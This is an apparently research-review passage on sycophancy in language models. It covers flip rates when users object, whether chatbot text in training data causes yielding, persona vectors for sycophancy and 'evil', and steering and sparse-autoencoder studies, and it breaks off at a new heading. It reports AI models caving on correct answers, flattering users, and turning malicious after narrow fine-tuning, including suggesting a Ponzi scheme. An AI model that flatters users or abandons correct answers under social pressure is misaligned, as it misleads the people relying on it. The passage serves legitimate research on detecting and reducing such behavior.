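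Base models do defer, but modestly, and much of this push occurs because a letter becomes more likely once it has appeared, not because the model trusts the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, but it still raised the probability of B, with between half and all of the push of a professor's statement. Compared with this bare mention, a professor's statement or the user's opinion added only about one unit of push in the base models, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A stranger who is almost always wrong added roughly nothing.

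Post-training increased the extra influence of the professor and the user to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In the models built on Llama 3.1, it stayed about the same as in the base model.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured the effect of individual attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, when a prompt contained a wrong answer. It tested the same Llama base model and its post-trained version. The ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.118 in the base model and 0.117 in the post-trained version, so the mechanism for following a wrong claim was in place before post-training. However, the base model's prompt stated the wrong answer as a fact rather than as a user's opinion, so the result shows that the model follows claims but does not show that it tries to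 please anyone.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave base and finished models from five families questions with misleading cues, including a user's wrong guess, worked examples with wrong answers and an invented earlier reply by the assistant. They counted a flip when a model answered the plain question correctly but switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a finished model. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 also flipped less than 4% as often as their finished versions. Only Qwen2.5 flipped more as a base model, with 5,580 flips against about 3,680.

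The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the base models had fewer correct answers that could flip. Llama 3.1 had about 3,200 usable cases as a base model and 12,700 as an assistant. But the flip rates are still very far apart, at 0.3% for the base model and 47% for the assistant. Base models hold their answers less firmly and should flip more often, so firmness can't explain the gap.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the same prompts as the finished models, and when the cue was a misleading argument, most of the base models rarely produced a readable answer letter. A base model that mostly favored one letter would get some questions right by luck and then keep those answers whatever the cue. This is only a possibility, and the chat format alone doesn't fully explain the result, because Yao and colleagues also tested base models in that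 format and still found deference. Gupta and colleagues did find a trace of the user's suggestion in the base models' activations, clearer than for any other cue, so the base models may have represented the suggestion without acting on it.

Even this study offers little evidence that rewards create the behavior. In OLMo 2, the only model family that Gupta and colleagues followed through every released training stage, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

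### Giving up an answer under pressure

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups, from least to most firmly held. The base models of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up at most 20% of their answers in every group and almost none in the firmest. The base model of Qwen2.5 gave up more than 20% only in the two least firmly held groups. They left out the base model of OLMo 2 because it stopped answering with a letter.

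The finished models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. In Tülu 3, this capitulation was highest right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it rose at each stage. Post-training therefore seems to increase capitulation, but supervised fine-tuning is enough to start it.

The contrast between base and finished models is less clear when the user names an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the finished models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched on about half, however firmly it had held the original answer, while Mistral's base version kept the answers it had held most firmly. The finding that base models rarely give in therefore holds when the user objects without naming an alternative, though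 even then Yao and colleagues note an exception on a set of questions with only two options.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict it, but the study probably didn't test base models. After a polite "are you sure?", Gemma 3 dropped 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 3.2 dropped 51.7%. Yao and colleagues cite this as a result about base models, but "base" in the study's tables means a model without the study's intervention. The sample replies also open with phrases typical of a chat assistant, such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!"

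In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that capitulation increases mainly during preference training. Olmo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers when challenged after supervised fine-tuning, and 32% after preference training with DPO. In Tülu 3, the share fell slightly at the same step, and the team attributes the difference to the models that generated the preference data. Their results show that preference training can increase capitulation, but they did not test a base model, so the results do not show at which stage it began.

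### Why the results on capitulation differ

These studies all test whether a model keeps an answer under some kind of pressure, but the tests have little else in common:

| Study | First answer | Pressure | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | The model's own | A wrong answer with invented support | Judge model reads free-form answers | Base models give up 59% to 78% |
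| Yao and colleagues | The model's own | A bare objection | Probabilities of answer letters | Base models mostly give up 20% or less |
| Genadi and colleagues | The model's own | A bare objection | Judge model reads free-form answers | 41% and 52%, probably in chat models |
| Blank and colleagues | The model's own, always correct | 11 challenges of varying force | Multiple-choice answers | 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO; no base model |
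| Gupta and colleagues | None, or an invented one | A misleading cue | Probabilities of answer letters | Four of five base models rarely flip |

The content of the pressure probably explains much of the difference between the SycEval scores and those of Yao and colleagues. Rebuttals in SycEval contain invented justifications and citations, so a model that changes its answer may be gullible, but it has received something that looks like evidence. Half of the rebuttals also come before the question, in a fresh prompt, so the model has no earlier answer to give up. These cases test whether a model defers to a claim, and Yao and colleagues found such deference in every base model.

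How often a model gives up a correct answer also depends on how strongly it favors that answer. After SFT, Olmo 3 gave up 60.5% of its correct answers on SycEval but only 12% in the test by Blank and colleagues, which used only questions that every model in their study answered correctly. Those questions are probably easy ones, on which a model strongly favors the correct answer, so a challenge without supporting evidence is less likely to change it. SycEval asks for free-form answers to mathematical and medical questions, where a model can more easily be right but unsure.

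The results also depend on whether the first answer is the model's own. A model may barely favor an answer that researchers wrote into the conversation, or not favor it at all, so dropping it can look like capitulation even if the model would never have given that answer. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of 741 checkpoints, Huang and Cai (2026) planted the first answers and found that an early version of Olmo 3 dropped 46% of them after a neutral remark. A planted answer can also draw the model toward it. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the finished OLMo 2 model switched to a wrong answer about 99% of the time when the conversation falsely showed it giving that answer earlier.

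The scoring method can shift the results in either direction. Base models often stray into new questions or unfinished text, and a judge model may mark such a reply as a wrong answer when the model has not changed its answer. Yang and colleagues filtered out many of these replies but concede that errors may remain. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters avoids the problem, and Yao and colleagues confirmed that the letter a model wrote almost always matched the most probable one. But this method measures only the first letter of a reply, and a model might reach a different answer if it wrote out its reasoning.

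## Does the behavior come from human writing or from chatbot text in the training data?

The base models that Yang and colleagues tested all finished pretraining after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people have posted chatbot replies on the web, and developers have added example conversations to pretraining data. A recent base model that agrees with users may therefore be imitating ChatGPT rather than people. If rewards based on human ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic, the base model's sycophancy would then come indirectly from those rewards.

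A small amount of such text may be enough. Researchers usually test base models with transcripts labeled "User" and "Assistant". Few documents from 2020 looked like that, but in text from 2025, "Assistant" most likely refers to a chatbot.

Human writing seems to be enough to teach some models to defer to an opinion stated in the question. It is still unknown whether human writing also teaches them to abandon an answer they have already given.

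### How much chatbot text do training corpora hold?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, which implies it was about 11% that month. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer who favors well-known sites gets less AI text.

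*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found a lower share, 10% of English pages in July 2026. The study counted only the pages that a single detector flagged and didn't correct for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Chatbot mannerisms have also spread. On those newer pages, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Flattery could spread in the same way, but neither study measured it.

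These figures are weak evidence of how many chat transcripts a corpus holds, because a business that has a chatbot write its home page isn't publishing a conversation with it. Conversations of any kind are rare on the web. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), GPT-4 classified 10,000 texts from C4, a web corpus that predates ChatGPT, and labeled about 2.7% of them conversational. If chatbot transcripts added a hypothetical 1% to such a corpus, they would make up more than a quarter of its conversations. Nobody seems to have measured the real share.

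Developers also add chatbot text on purpose. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024) reported that several already included instruction-style conversations in the last phase of pretraining. For the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, 1.2% of the text in the last pretraining stage came from the developers' own fine-tuning data, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Ettinger and colleagues took 1.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix (1.1 billion tokens) from the conversations used to fine-tune Tülu 3. Another 5% came from Flan, a collection of benchmark questions rewritten as instructions, whose answers are mostly short and sound little like a chatbot.

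In a short test run, Ettinger and colleagues showed how readily a base model picks up habits from chat data. They left the chat format's special markers in the Tülu 3 conversations, and the resulting model wrote those markers in its answers. It scored 0 on a set of school math problems, compared with 49 when trained without the markers, mainly because the grading program could not read its answers. For the final mix, the team removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines.

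### The peanut-cookie trial

Huang and Cai looked for the point in training when models start to yield to users. They examined 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages (training paths from a base model to a released one).

Each trial begins with a short first-person story. In one of them, the narrator bakes cookies for a friend and replaces the chocolate chips with peanuts, because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer, and they run each story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then does one of the following:

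- states an opinion, such as being fairly confident that the action was acceptable;
- challenges the verdict without naming another one, for example with "Are you sure?";
- makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening.

Finally the user asks for the verdict again, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two verdict words. A flip is a change from the planted verdict to the other one. Models sometimes flip even after the neutral remark, so Huang and Cai subtract those cases:

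yielding = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after the neutral remark

They compute the same difference for challenges. Two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base model show why the subtraction matters. On the cookie story, the opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 in Nous Research's Hermes 3, a yielding score of 0.82, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant, a score of 0.11. Both models usually flipped after the opinion, but Meta's also flipped about half the time without it.

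Since the researchers plant both verdicts, a flip can also correct a mistake. The score measures how much the user's words sway the model, whether or not it ends up wrong.

### Three training histories

Results from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model seem to support the chatbot-text explanation. Its average yielding score rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 only 2,000 steps into mid-training, the stage that introduces instruction data.

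Part of this jump seems to come from the model getting better at following a conversation. Before mid-training, it flipped 46% of the planted verdicts after the neutral remark and about 70% after an opposing opinion. At step 2,000, the rates were about 32% and 91%. Fewer flips after the neutral remark therefore account for about two fifths of the increase in the score, and more flips after an opinion account for the other three fifths.

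Huang and Cai also tested deference without a planted verdict, by putting the user's opinion in the first message. This kind of deference hardly changed when mid-training began. Both before and after, switching the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of the answer "wrong" by about 67 percentage points. So Olmo 3 already deferred to opinions before its developers added the instruction data, and mid-training mainly changed how it responded when the conversation contained an earlier verdict. The score for challenges rose a little later, from −0.03 at step 2,000 to 0.17 at step 4,000.

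The timing can't show which data caused the change, because mid-training also brought in new mathematics, code and reasoning text.

K2-Horizon, a 3.7-billion-parameter model from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), already yielded at the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured. Its score showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. The model might have learned to yield from ordinary web text alone, but it could also have learned from "SFT-style data" if it saw such data early on. The dataset page for IFM's *Pretrain-Behaviors* lists that kind of data among the datasets of the K2 Horizon series.

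Apertus, the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, is evidence against a simple version of the chatbot-text explanation. Its developers added English and multilingual instruction data, including part of Flan, during pretraining (*Apertus*, 2025). The yielding score of the 8-billion-parameter version still stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, with no lasting trend. It rose only at supervised fine-tuning, from 0.10 to 0.27, and reached 0.30 in the released model. Adding instruction data during pretraining is therefore not always enough to make a model yield. The type of data may matter, since a benchmark question with a short answer doesn't show a user objecting or an assistant backing down.

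In most of the lineages, the base model already yielded. Across 29 of them, the score typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training lowered Olmo 3's score in the ordinary chat version and raised it in the reasoning version.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can have the same average score but yield on different stories. Huang and Cai therefore also recorded how much each model yielded on each of 240 stories, and asked how early in training the pattern across stories appears.

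They tried to predict a released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint. The first prediction used only the checkpoint's answers without pressure, because some questions are shaky for any model. The second also used the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding. They then calculated how much of the remaining error this extra information removed:

share removed = 1 − (error with the pattern) / (error without it)

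A value of 100% means a perfect prediction, and 0% means that the checkpoint's pattern did not help at all. They made the same comparison with "siblings", models that developers had trained from the same base in a different way. For yielding to a stated opinion, the shares were:

| Released model | Its base model | Its own SFT stage | Its own preference stage | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
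| Tülu 3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat version | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% |

The base model may yield a great deal, but its pattern of yielding is almost no help in determining whether the behavior comes from human writing or chatbot text. Most of the pattern forms during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It also keeps changing during pretraining, so in most model lineages, one checkpoint's pattern predicts little of the next one's.

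These results weaken a strong version of the inheritance claim, in which a finished assistant still relies on the base model's predictions about which opinions people tend to share. If it did, the assistant and its base model should yield on similar questions, and mostly they don't. Post-training may still preserve which sources a model defers to most, as Yao and colleagues found, while changing which questions it yields on.

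Some of the base model's pattern may also persist in a form that its answers don't reveal. When Huang and Cai added the internal activations of the Olmo 3 base models to the prediction, they removed a further 7% of the error for the 7-billion-parameter models and 17% to 18% for the 32-billion-parameter models. Activations from unrelated models also helped, though usually less, so some of this information isn't specific to the lineage.

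Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning left more of the base model's pattern in place. For five versions of Olmo 3 trained this way, using the base model's pattern to predict all types of pressure together reduced the error by 33% to 94%. How much a finished model inherits therefore depends on the kind of post-training, and most commercial assistants go through supervised fine-tuning.

Results from a sibling model are a poor guide to a released model's weaknesses. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 70B yielded most. They found 90% of these questions using the checkpoint from the model's own preference stage and 50% using the sibling, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

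### Models from before ChatGPT

None of the 30 lineages is older than ChatGPT, so Huang and Cai's results can't separate the effects of human text from those of chatbot text. Anthropic's 2022 base models and Google's PaLM tended to agree with users' opinions, and they can't have learned this from ChatGPT because they came before it. OpenAI's davinci, from 2020, hardly showed this tendency, so human text doesn't always produce it.

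The tests on these older models covered only deference to an opinion in the first message. Olmo 3 also showed this deference before its training included instruction data, so the old and new evidence agree on this behavior. There seem to be no comparable tests of capitulation or of flattery in open-ended advice for base models from before ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of flattery only in recent models.

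Researchers could fill part of this gap without training a new model. The Pythia models from the nonprofit EleutherAI were trained on a corpus compiled in 2020, and their checkpoints are public. But they are small by current standards, and Huang and Cai's trial works only with a model that can tell clearly wrong actions from acceptable ones. A Pythia model might not yield simply because it couldn't follow the conversation.

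A recent model with less chatbot text in its training data would be a better match for today's assistants. Microsoft (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and chose not to add synthetic data. Its web text may still include some AI-written pages, and the model differs from Olmo 3 in many other ways. A difference in yielding between the two would not show that chatbot text was the cause.

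### An experiment that could settle it

To isolate the cause, researchers would have to pretrain several models that differ only in a small part of their data. All of them would learn from web text collected before late 2022, with no instruction data. One model would get nothing else, and in each of the others, one of these would replace about 1% of the text:

- conversations with a sycophantic chatbot;
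- conversations with a chatbot that changes its answers only for good reasons;
- conversations between people, in the same turn-by-turn format.

If the model trained only on the older web text yielded as much as the other versions, human writing would be enough to produce the behavior. If only the first kind of conversation increased yielding, the model would be copying sycophantic chatbots. If all three kinds increased it equally, the likely cause would be practice with conversations in general. The fall in Olmo 3's flips after the neutral remark already partly suggests this. The researchers would need to train each version more than once, because Huang and Cai's error estimates cover differences between questions but not between repeated training runs. Some pretraining experiments have removed text about AI, but they don't settle this question because that filtering mainly removes discussion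 of AI, not replies written by it.

Repeating only mid-training would take less compute. Ettinger and colleagues have already compared two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with instruction and reasoning data and one without. They tested only abilities, and the run with the added data did better on every measure. Running the peanut-cookie trial on those two models would show whether that data also increased yielding. It couldn't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the reasoning data. It also couldn't show what AI-written web pages had contributed, because both models started from the same pretrained model.

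## How does a model represent manipulative traits learned in pretraining?

Language models seem to represent many character traits as directions in their activations, the lists of numbers they compute for each token. Olmo 3 had usable directions for sycophancy and malice after 0.22% of pretraining, long before its developers added instruction data. Later training therefore doesn't have to create these traits from nothing. But a model also needs such directions to predict the text of a novel with a flatterer in it, and having them does not make the model itself flatter people.

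### How a persona vector is made

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the usual method for finding one in *Persona Vectors* (2025), working with finished assistants. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. For sycophancy it works like this:

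1. The researchers write two opposite prompts, one that calls for a flatterer and one that calls for an honest person.
2. The model responds to the same set of questions or situations under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short on either.
4. They average the activations at one layer of the model over the remaining responses, separately for the two prompts, and subtract:

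v = mean(trait) − mean(opposite)

Subtracting the honest responses' average activation from the flattering responses' average gives v, and mostly cancels out what the two groups share, such as their topics. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If the flattering responses average (4, 1, 2) and the honest ones average (1, 1, 6), then v = (3, 0, −4), which has length 5.

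The subtraction always gives some vector, whether or not the model uses it for anything. Flattering responses might contain more exclamation marks, and v might partly encode those. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own sycophancy direction, and *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images, makes it about classifiers trained to read concepts from activations. These methods find a correlation between activations and text. Steering tests whether the direction also affects what the model writes. While the model generates a response, the researchers add the vector to the activations h at that layer:

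h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. With μ = 6 and c = 0.5, the example vector becomes a push of (1.8, 0, −2.4). If this push causes the model to flatter people and a random push of the same length does not, the direction has a causal effect on flattery.

A failed steering test is weaker evidence about whether a model represents a trait than a successful one. In the middle layer of the small model Gemma 2, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found factual concepts that a nonlinear classifier could read but that steering did not affect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the distance between the model's average activations on examples with and without the behavior.

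### Persona vectors during pretraining

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them text about a character to continue. One prompt describes a man called Alex who feels compelled to please people, and the opposite prompt describes an Alex who prides himself on intellectual honesty. Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, such as one in which someone asks Alex whether a friend's business plan is really so brilliant.

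The team did this at 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Their definition of evil covers maliciously seeking to harm people, manipulate them or make them suffer. They then steered the model on 20 new situations that didn't describe Alex's character and measured how much the judge's score rose.

At the first two checkpoints, after 4 and 8 billion tokens, the researchers could not build any vectors because the model's continuations were incoherent or didn't show the trait. After 13 billion tokens, they could build vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, which raised the trait scores by 10, 12 and 17 points, respectively. Those 13 billion tokens are 0.22% of pretraining, but as much text as about 130,000 novels. The traits may have formed even earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent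 sentences. Humor developed more slowly, and its vector never raised the score by more than 9 points in the base model.

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors computed after shuffling the labels marking which responses showed the trait. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls.

The early result is less certain for sycophancy than for impoliteness. The effect of the sycophancy vector was not statistically significant at four of the next six checkpoints. It reached 42 points after 415 billion tokens and was back at 16 by the end.

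After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the model normally continued the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by saying he would produce things nobody else could. With the "evil" vector added, it wrote that Alex killed his competitors. The judge counts this as evil, but it would count a guilt trip as evil too, so the score doesn't measure manipulation specifically.

The vectors also changed direction during pretraining, mostly early on. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

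Even at the end, the model had no single direction for evil. The team also extracted the vector from dialogues and from short stories, and any two of the three versions had a similarity below 0.5. Each version still made the model more evil in the other formats, though not always by a statistically significant amount. A single vector is therefore a rough summary of a trait. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is most reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions.

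In the sycophantic continuations, Alex often went along with a doubtful premise but rarely validated anyone's feelings. Emotional validation increases mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the base model's vector may represent a yes-man more than a comforting chatbot, although the prompts could explain some of this pattern.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training, and the evil and impolite vectors already worked there. The sycophancy vector narrowly missed statistical significance at that checkpoint but worked at most later ones. The replication supports the claim that these directions form during pretraining, but it can't confirm that they form in the first fraction of a percent of training.

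### Steering the finished assistant with early vectors

If post-training had replaced the base model's representation of sycophancy with a new one, a vector from pretraining should have no effect on the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by adding vectors from the base model's checkpoints to the final chat version of Olmo 3. The judge's scores, out of 100, changed by:

| Vector taken after | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
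|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | no vector |
| 84 billion tokens | +3.4 | +4.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| The whole base model training | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

The table supports the conclusion that the assistant still uses directions the base model had by the end of its training. The paper concludes that vectors from very early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, but the table supports this less well. The early sycophancy vectors do steer it, though the effect is small. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but it is only a tenth of a point, which no user would notice. The impolite vectors had no reliable effect unless they came from about halfway through pretraining or later.

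In Apertus, the evil vectors also had little effect on the finished assistant, changing its score by at most 9 points. Sycophancy vectors had a much larger effect. Eight of the nine that the team took from 1.7 trillion tokens of pretraining onward raised the assistant's score by 17 to 31 points.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that post-training suppresses evil and sycophancy mainly during direct preference optimization (DPO). They extracted new vectors for both traits from each version of Olmo 3 and steered that version with them. The effect of the evil vector fell from 32 points after supervised fine-tuning to 17 after DPO, and that of the sycophancy vector fell from 42 to 26. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, changed these figures less.

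The result for evil also holds with vectors from the base model. Averaged over the 15 checkpoints that produced a vector, their effect fell from 11.6 points after SFT to 4.1 after DPO. For sycophancy, the average rose slightly, from 6.2 to 7.2. Whether sycophancy is suppressed therefore depends on which vectors one uses.

A weaker response to steering doesn't necessarily mean less of the behavior. When Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 without steering, its sycophancy rose a little during DPO on all three of their benchmarks. One possible explanation for the weaker response is that steering can add less sycophancy to an answer that is already sycophantic.

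### Evidence that the directions come from human text

These experiments show when the directions form but not which texts produce them. Some evidence about the texts comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a model's activations down into "features". An autoencoder may find millions of features, but only a few are active on any given token. Researchers can see what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

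An early study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), examined features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was most active on lavish praise, such as a servant calling his master's wisdom unquestionable. Another was active on passages about influencing people, including advice on regaining a boss's favor.

The team then had a user claim to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The Assistant normally replied that the saying was old, but when the team set the praise feature to five times its highest observed value, the Assistant called the user an unmatched genius. The same feature therefore helped represent flattery between people and could make the Assistant flatter a user.

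In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar link for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field. When a version trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

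To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the training on bad advice and steered the model with each. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment best. In pretraining text, it was most active on toxic speech, usually quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment.

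Wang and colleagues suggest, in line with the persona selection model, that training on bad advice strengthened characters from pretraining who would give such advice. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found other features that made misaligned models behave well again when added. Subtracting these features from the original model did little to make it malicious.

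The toxic persona is not specifically a manipulator. The most relevant result on manipulation comes from Chen and colleagues, who broke their "evil" vector down into such features. According to Marks and colleagues, these included features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each active on pretraining text about its subject. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) repeated the decomposition with two kinds of autoencoder. With one, the highest-ranking features represented insulting speech and role-play as an evil character. With the other, both top features represented "jailbroken" chatbots, which users have tricked into ignoring their safety training. A finished model's representation of evil may therefore come partly from text about misbehaving chatbots rather than text about human villains.

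Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers look where it is easiest to find something. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later, so researchers would find a disproportionate number of features from pretraining.

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on pretraining data, and Templeton and colleagues trained theirs without chat transcripts, so almost any feature they found will be active on some ordinary text. A feature that first appeared in post-training could go unnoticed. The steering results still count as evidence, since features found this way didn't have to affect the Assistant. But because the methods could miss other features, nobody can say what share of an assistant's manipulative behavior depends on inherited ones.

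### Why a steerable direction is not a tendency

The steering formula shows what a tendency to flatter requires beyond a representation of flattery. The amount of a trait in the model's current activations is the projection

a = h · v / ‖v‖

Steering adds c · μ to the projection, whatever its value was before. A model's tendency to flatter depends on how high the projection is without steering, for instance when a user pastes in a poem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly used c = 0.5 for the base model, which adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Ordinary prompts might never move the projection that far. Templeton and colleagues set features well beyond the highest value they had observed, and they say that finding such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

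The base version of Olmo 3 has a direction for evil but hardly any tendency toward it. Its continuations of neutral prompts scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering, and about 14 when steered along that direction.

Sycophancy is also easy to induce. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, identified a sycophancy feature in each of three Qwen3.5 base models. In the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters, adding the feature made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic. Because the figure covers only answers that were independent to begin with, it doesn't measure how often the model is sycophantic without the added feature.

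The direction would be better evidence of a tendency if it were active on ordinary prompts and predicted which answers will be flattering. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found something similar for misalignment. Their toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice. The model still scored 0% on their misalignment test at that level, and bad behavior appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A feature's activity, unlike its mere existence, can therefore be an early sign of a tendency.

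Subtracting the direction is a more direct test. If a model flatters people unprompted and stops when researchers subtract the direction, the direction was contributing to the flattery. In the small Qwen model, subtracting the feature turned 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers into objective ones. This is some of the best evidence that such a representation contributes to sycophancy in a base model, although the model is recent enough to have also learned from chatbot text. Yang and colleagues got a smaller effect from subtracting their direction in the finished Olmo 3.

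Such tests need random directions for comparison, since flattery can drop simply because the researchers have disturbed the model. Wang, Zou and Wu instead added vectors during fine-tuning to keep the models from learning sycophancy. In the largest model, strong random vectors sometimes worked as well as the sycophancy feature.

Researchers could test whether a finished assistant's flattery is connected to pretraining by subtracting a flattery vector taken from the base model before it was trained on any instruction data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report only the effects of adding such a vector. If subtracting it reduced unprompted flattery as much as subtracting the assistant's own vector did, the assistant would be using an inherited representation to flatter people. SFT could still account for how often the assistant flatters, because it may have taught the assistant to use that representation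 more often.

None of these studies extracted a vector for guilt-tripping or for threats. A vector for "evil" is a poor substitute because it also covers murder and insults.

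## How do prompts and assigned roles bring out manipulative characters?

A prompt brings out a manipulative character in a base model by making that character the likely next speaker. With an assistant, the prompt is usually an instruction to play the character, which the model can follow, tone down or refuse. No studies seem to have given base models different roles and measured how often they flatter, guilt-trip or threaten in each one. The published rates for different roles come from assistants, and most tests of manipulation gave the assistant a reason to manipulate.

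### Starting a document and giving an instruction

Suppose a researcher wants to know how readily a base model writes guilt trips. The document begins: "Ruth's son phones to say he can't come home for Christmas. Ruth replies:". Small changes to this text affect what kind of person Ruth turns out to be:

- Genre: the heading "Scenes from a family comedy" makes a guilt trip more likely than "Phrases for learners of English".
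- Speaker label: "Ruth (his mother)" has more reason to complain than "Ruth (his travel agent)".
- Description: the text could mention that Ruth never asks for anything directly.
- Earlier turns: if Ruth has already sighed about cooking for one, she will probably go on in the same way.

A short description fits many possible characters. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that two runs from the same few traits can produce two different people. They don't consider this an error, because the traits fit both. A long life story, or a sample of someone's own dialogue, narrows the range. Because runs can differ, researchers need many continuations of each prompt, rather than one striking example, to measure how often it produces a manipulative character.

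Kang and colleagues also compared seven base models with their chat versions on five collections of conversations. The base models were given only the conversation so far, while the chat versions were also instructed to simulate the user. On average, the base models gave real human replies about the same probability as their own, while the chat versions gave human replies a much lower probability than their own. An assistant's imitation of a guilt-tripping mother may therefore be a stereotype, and weak evidence of what the base model would have written. Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they list sycophancy among the faults that base models don't share.

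A fair comparison of roles would change only the role. Yao and colleagues came close by changing just one line of the prompt, but that line changed who made a claim rather than which character the model was playing.

### Having someone to talk to

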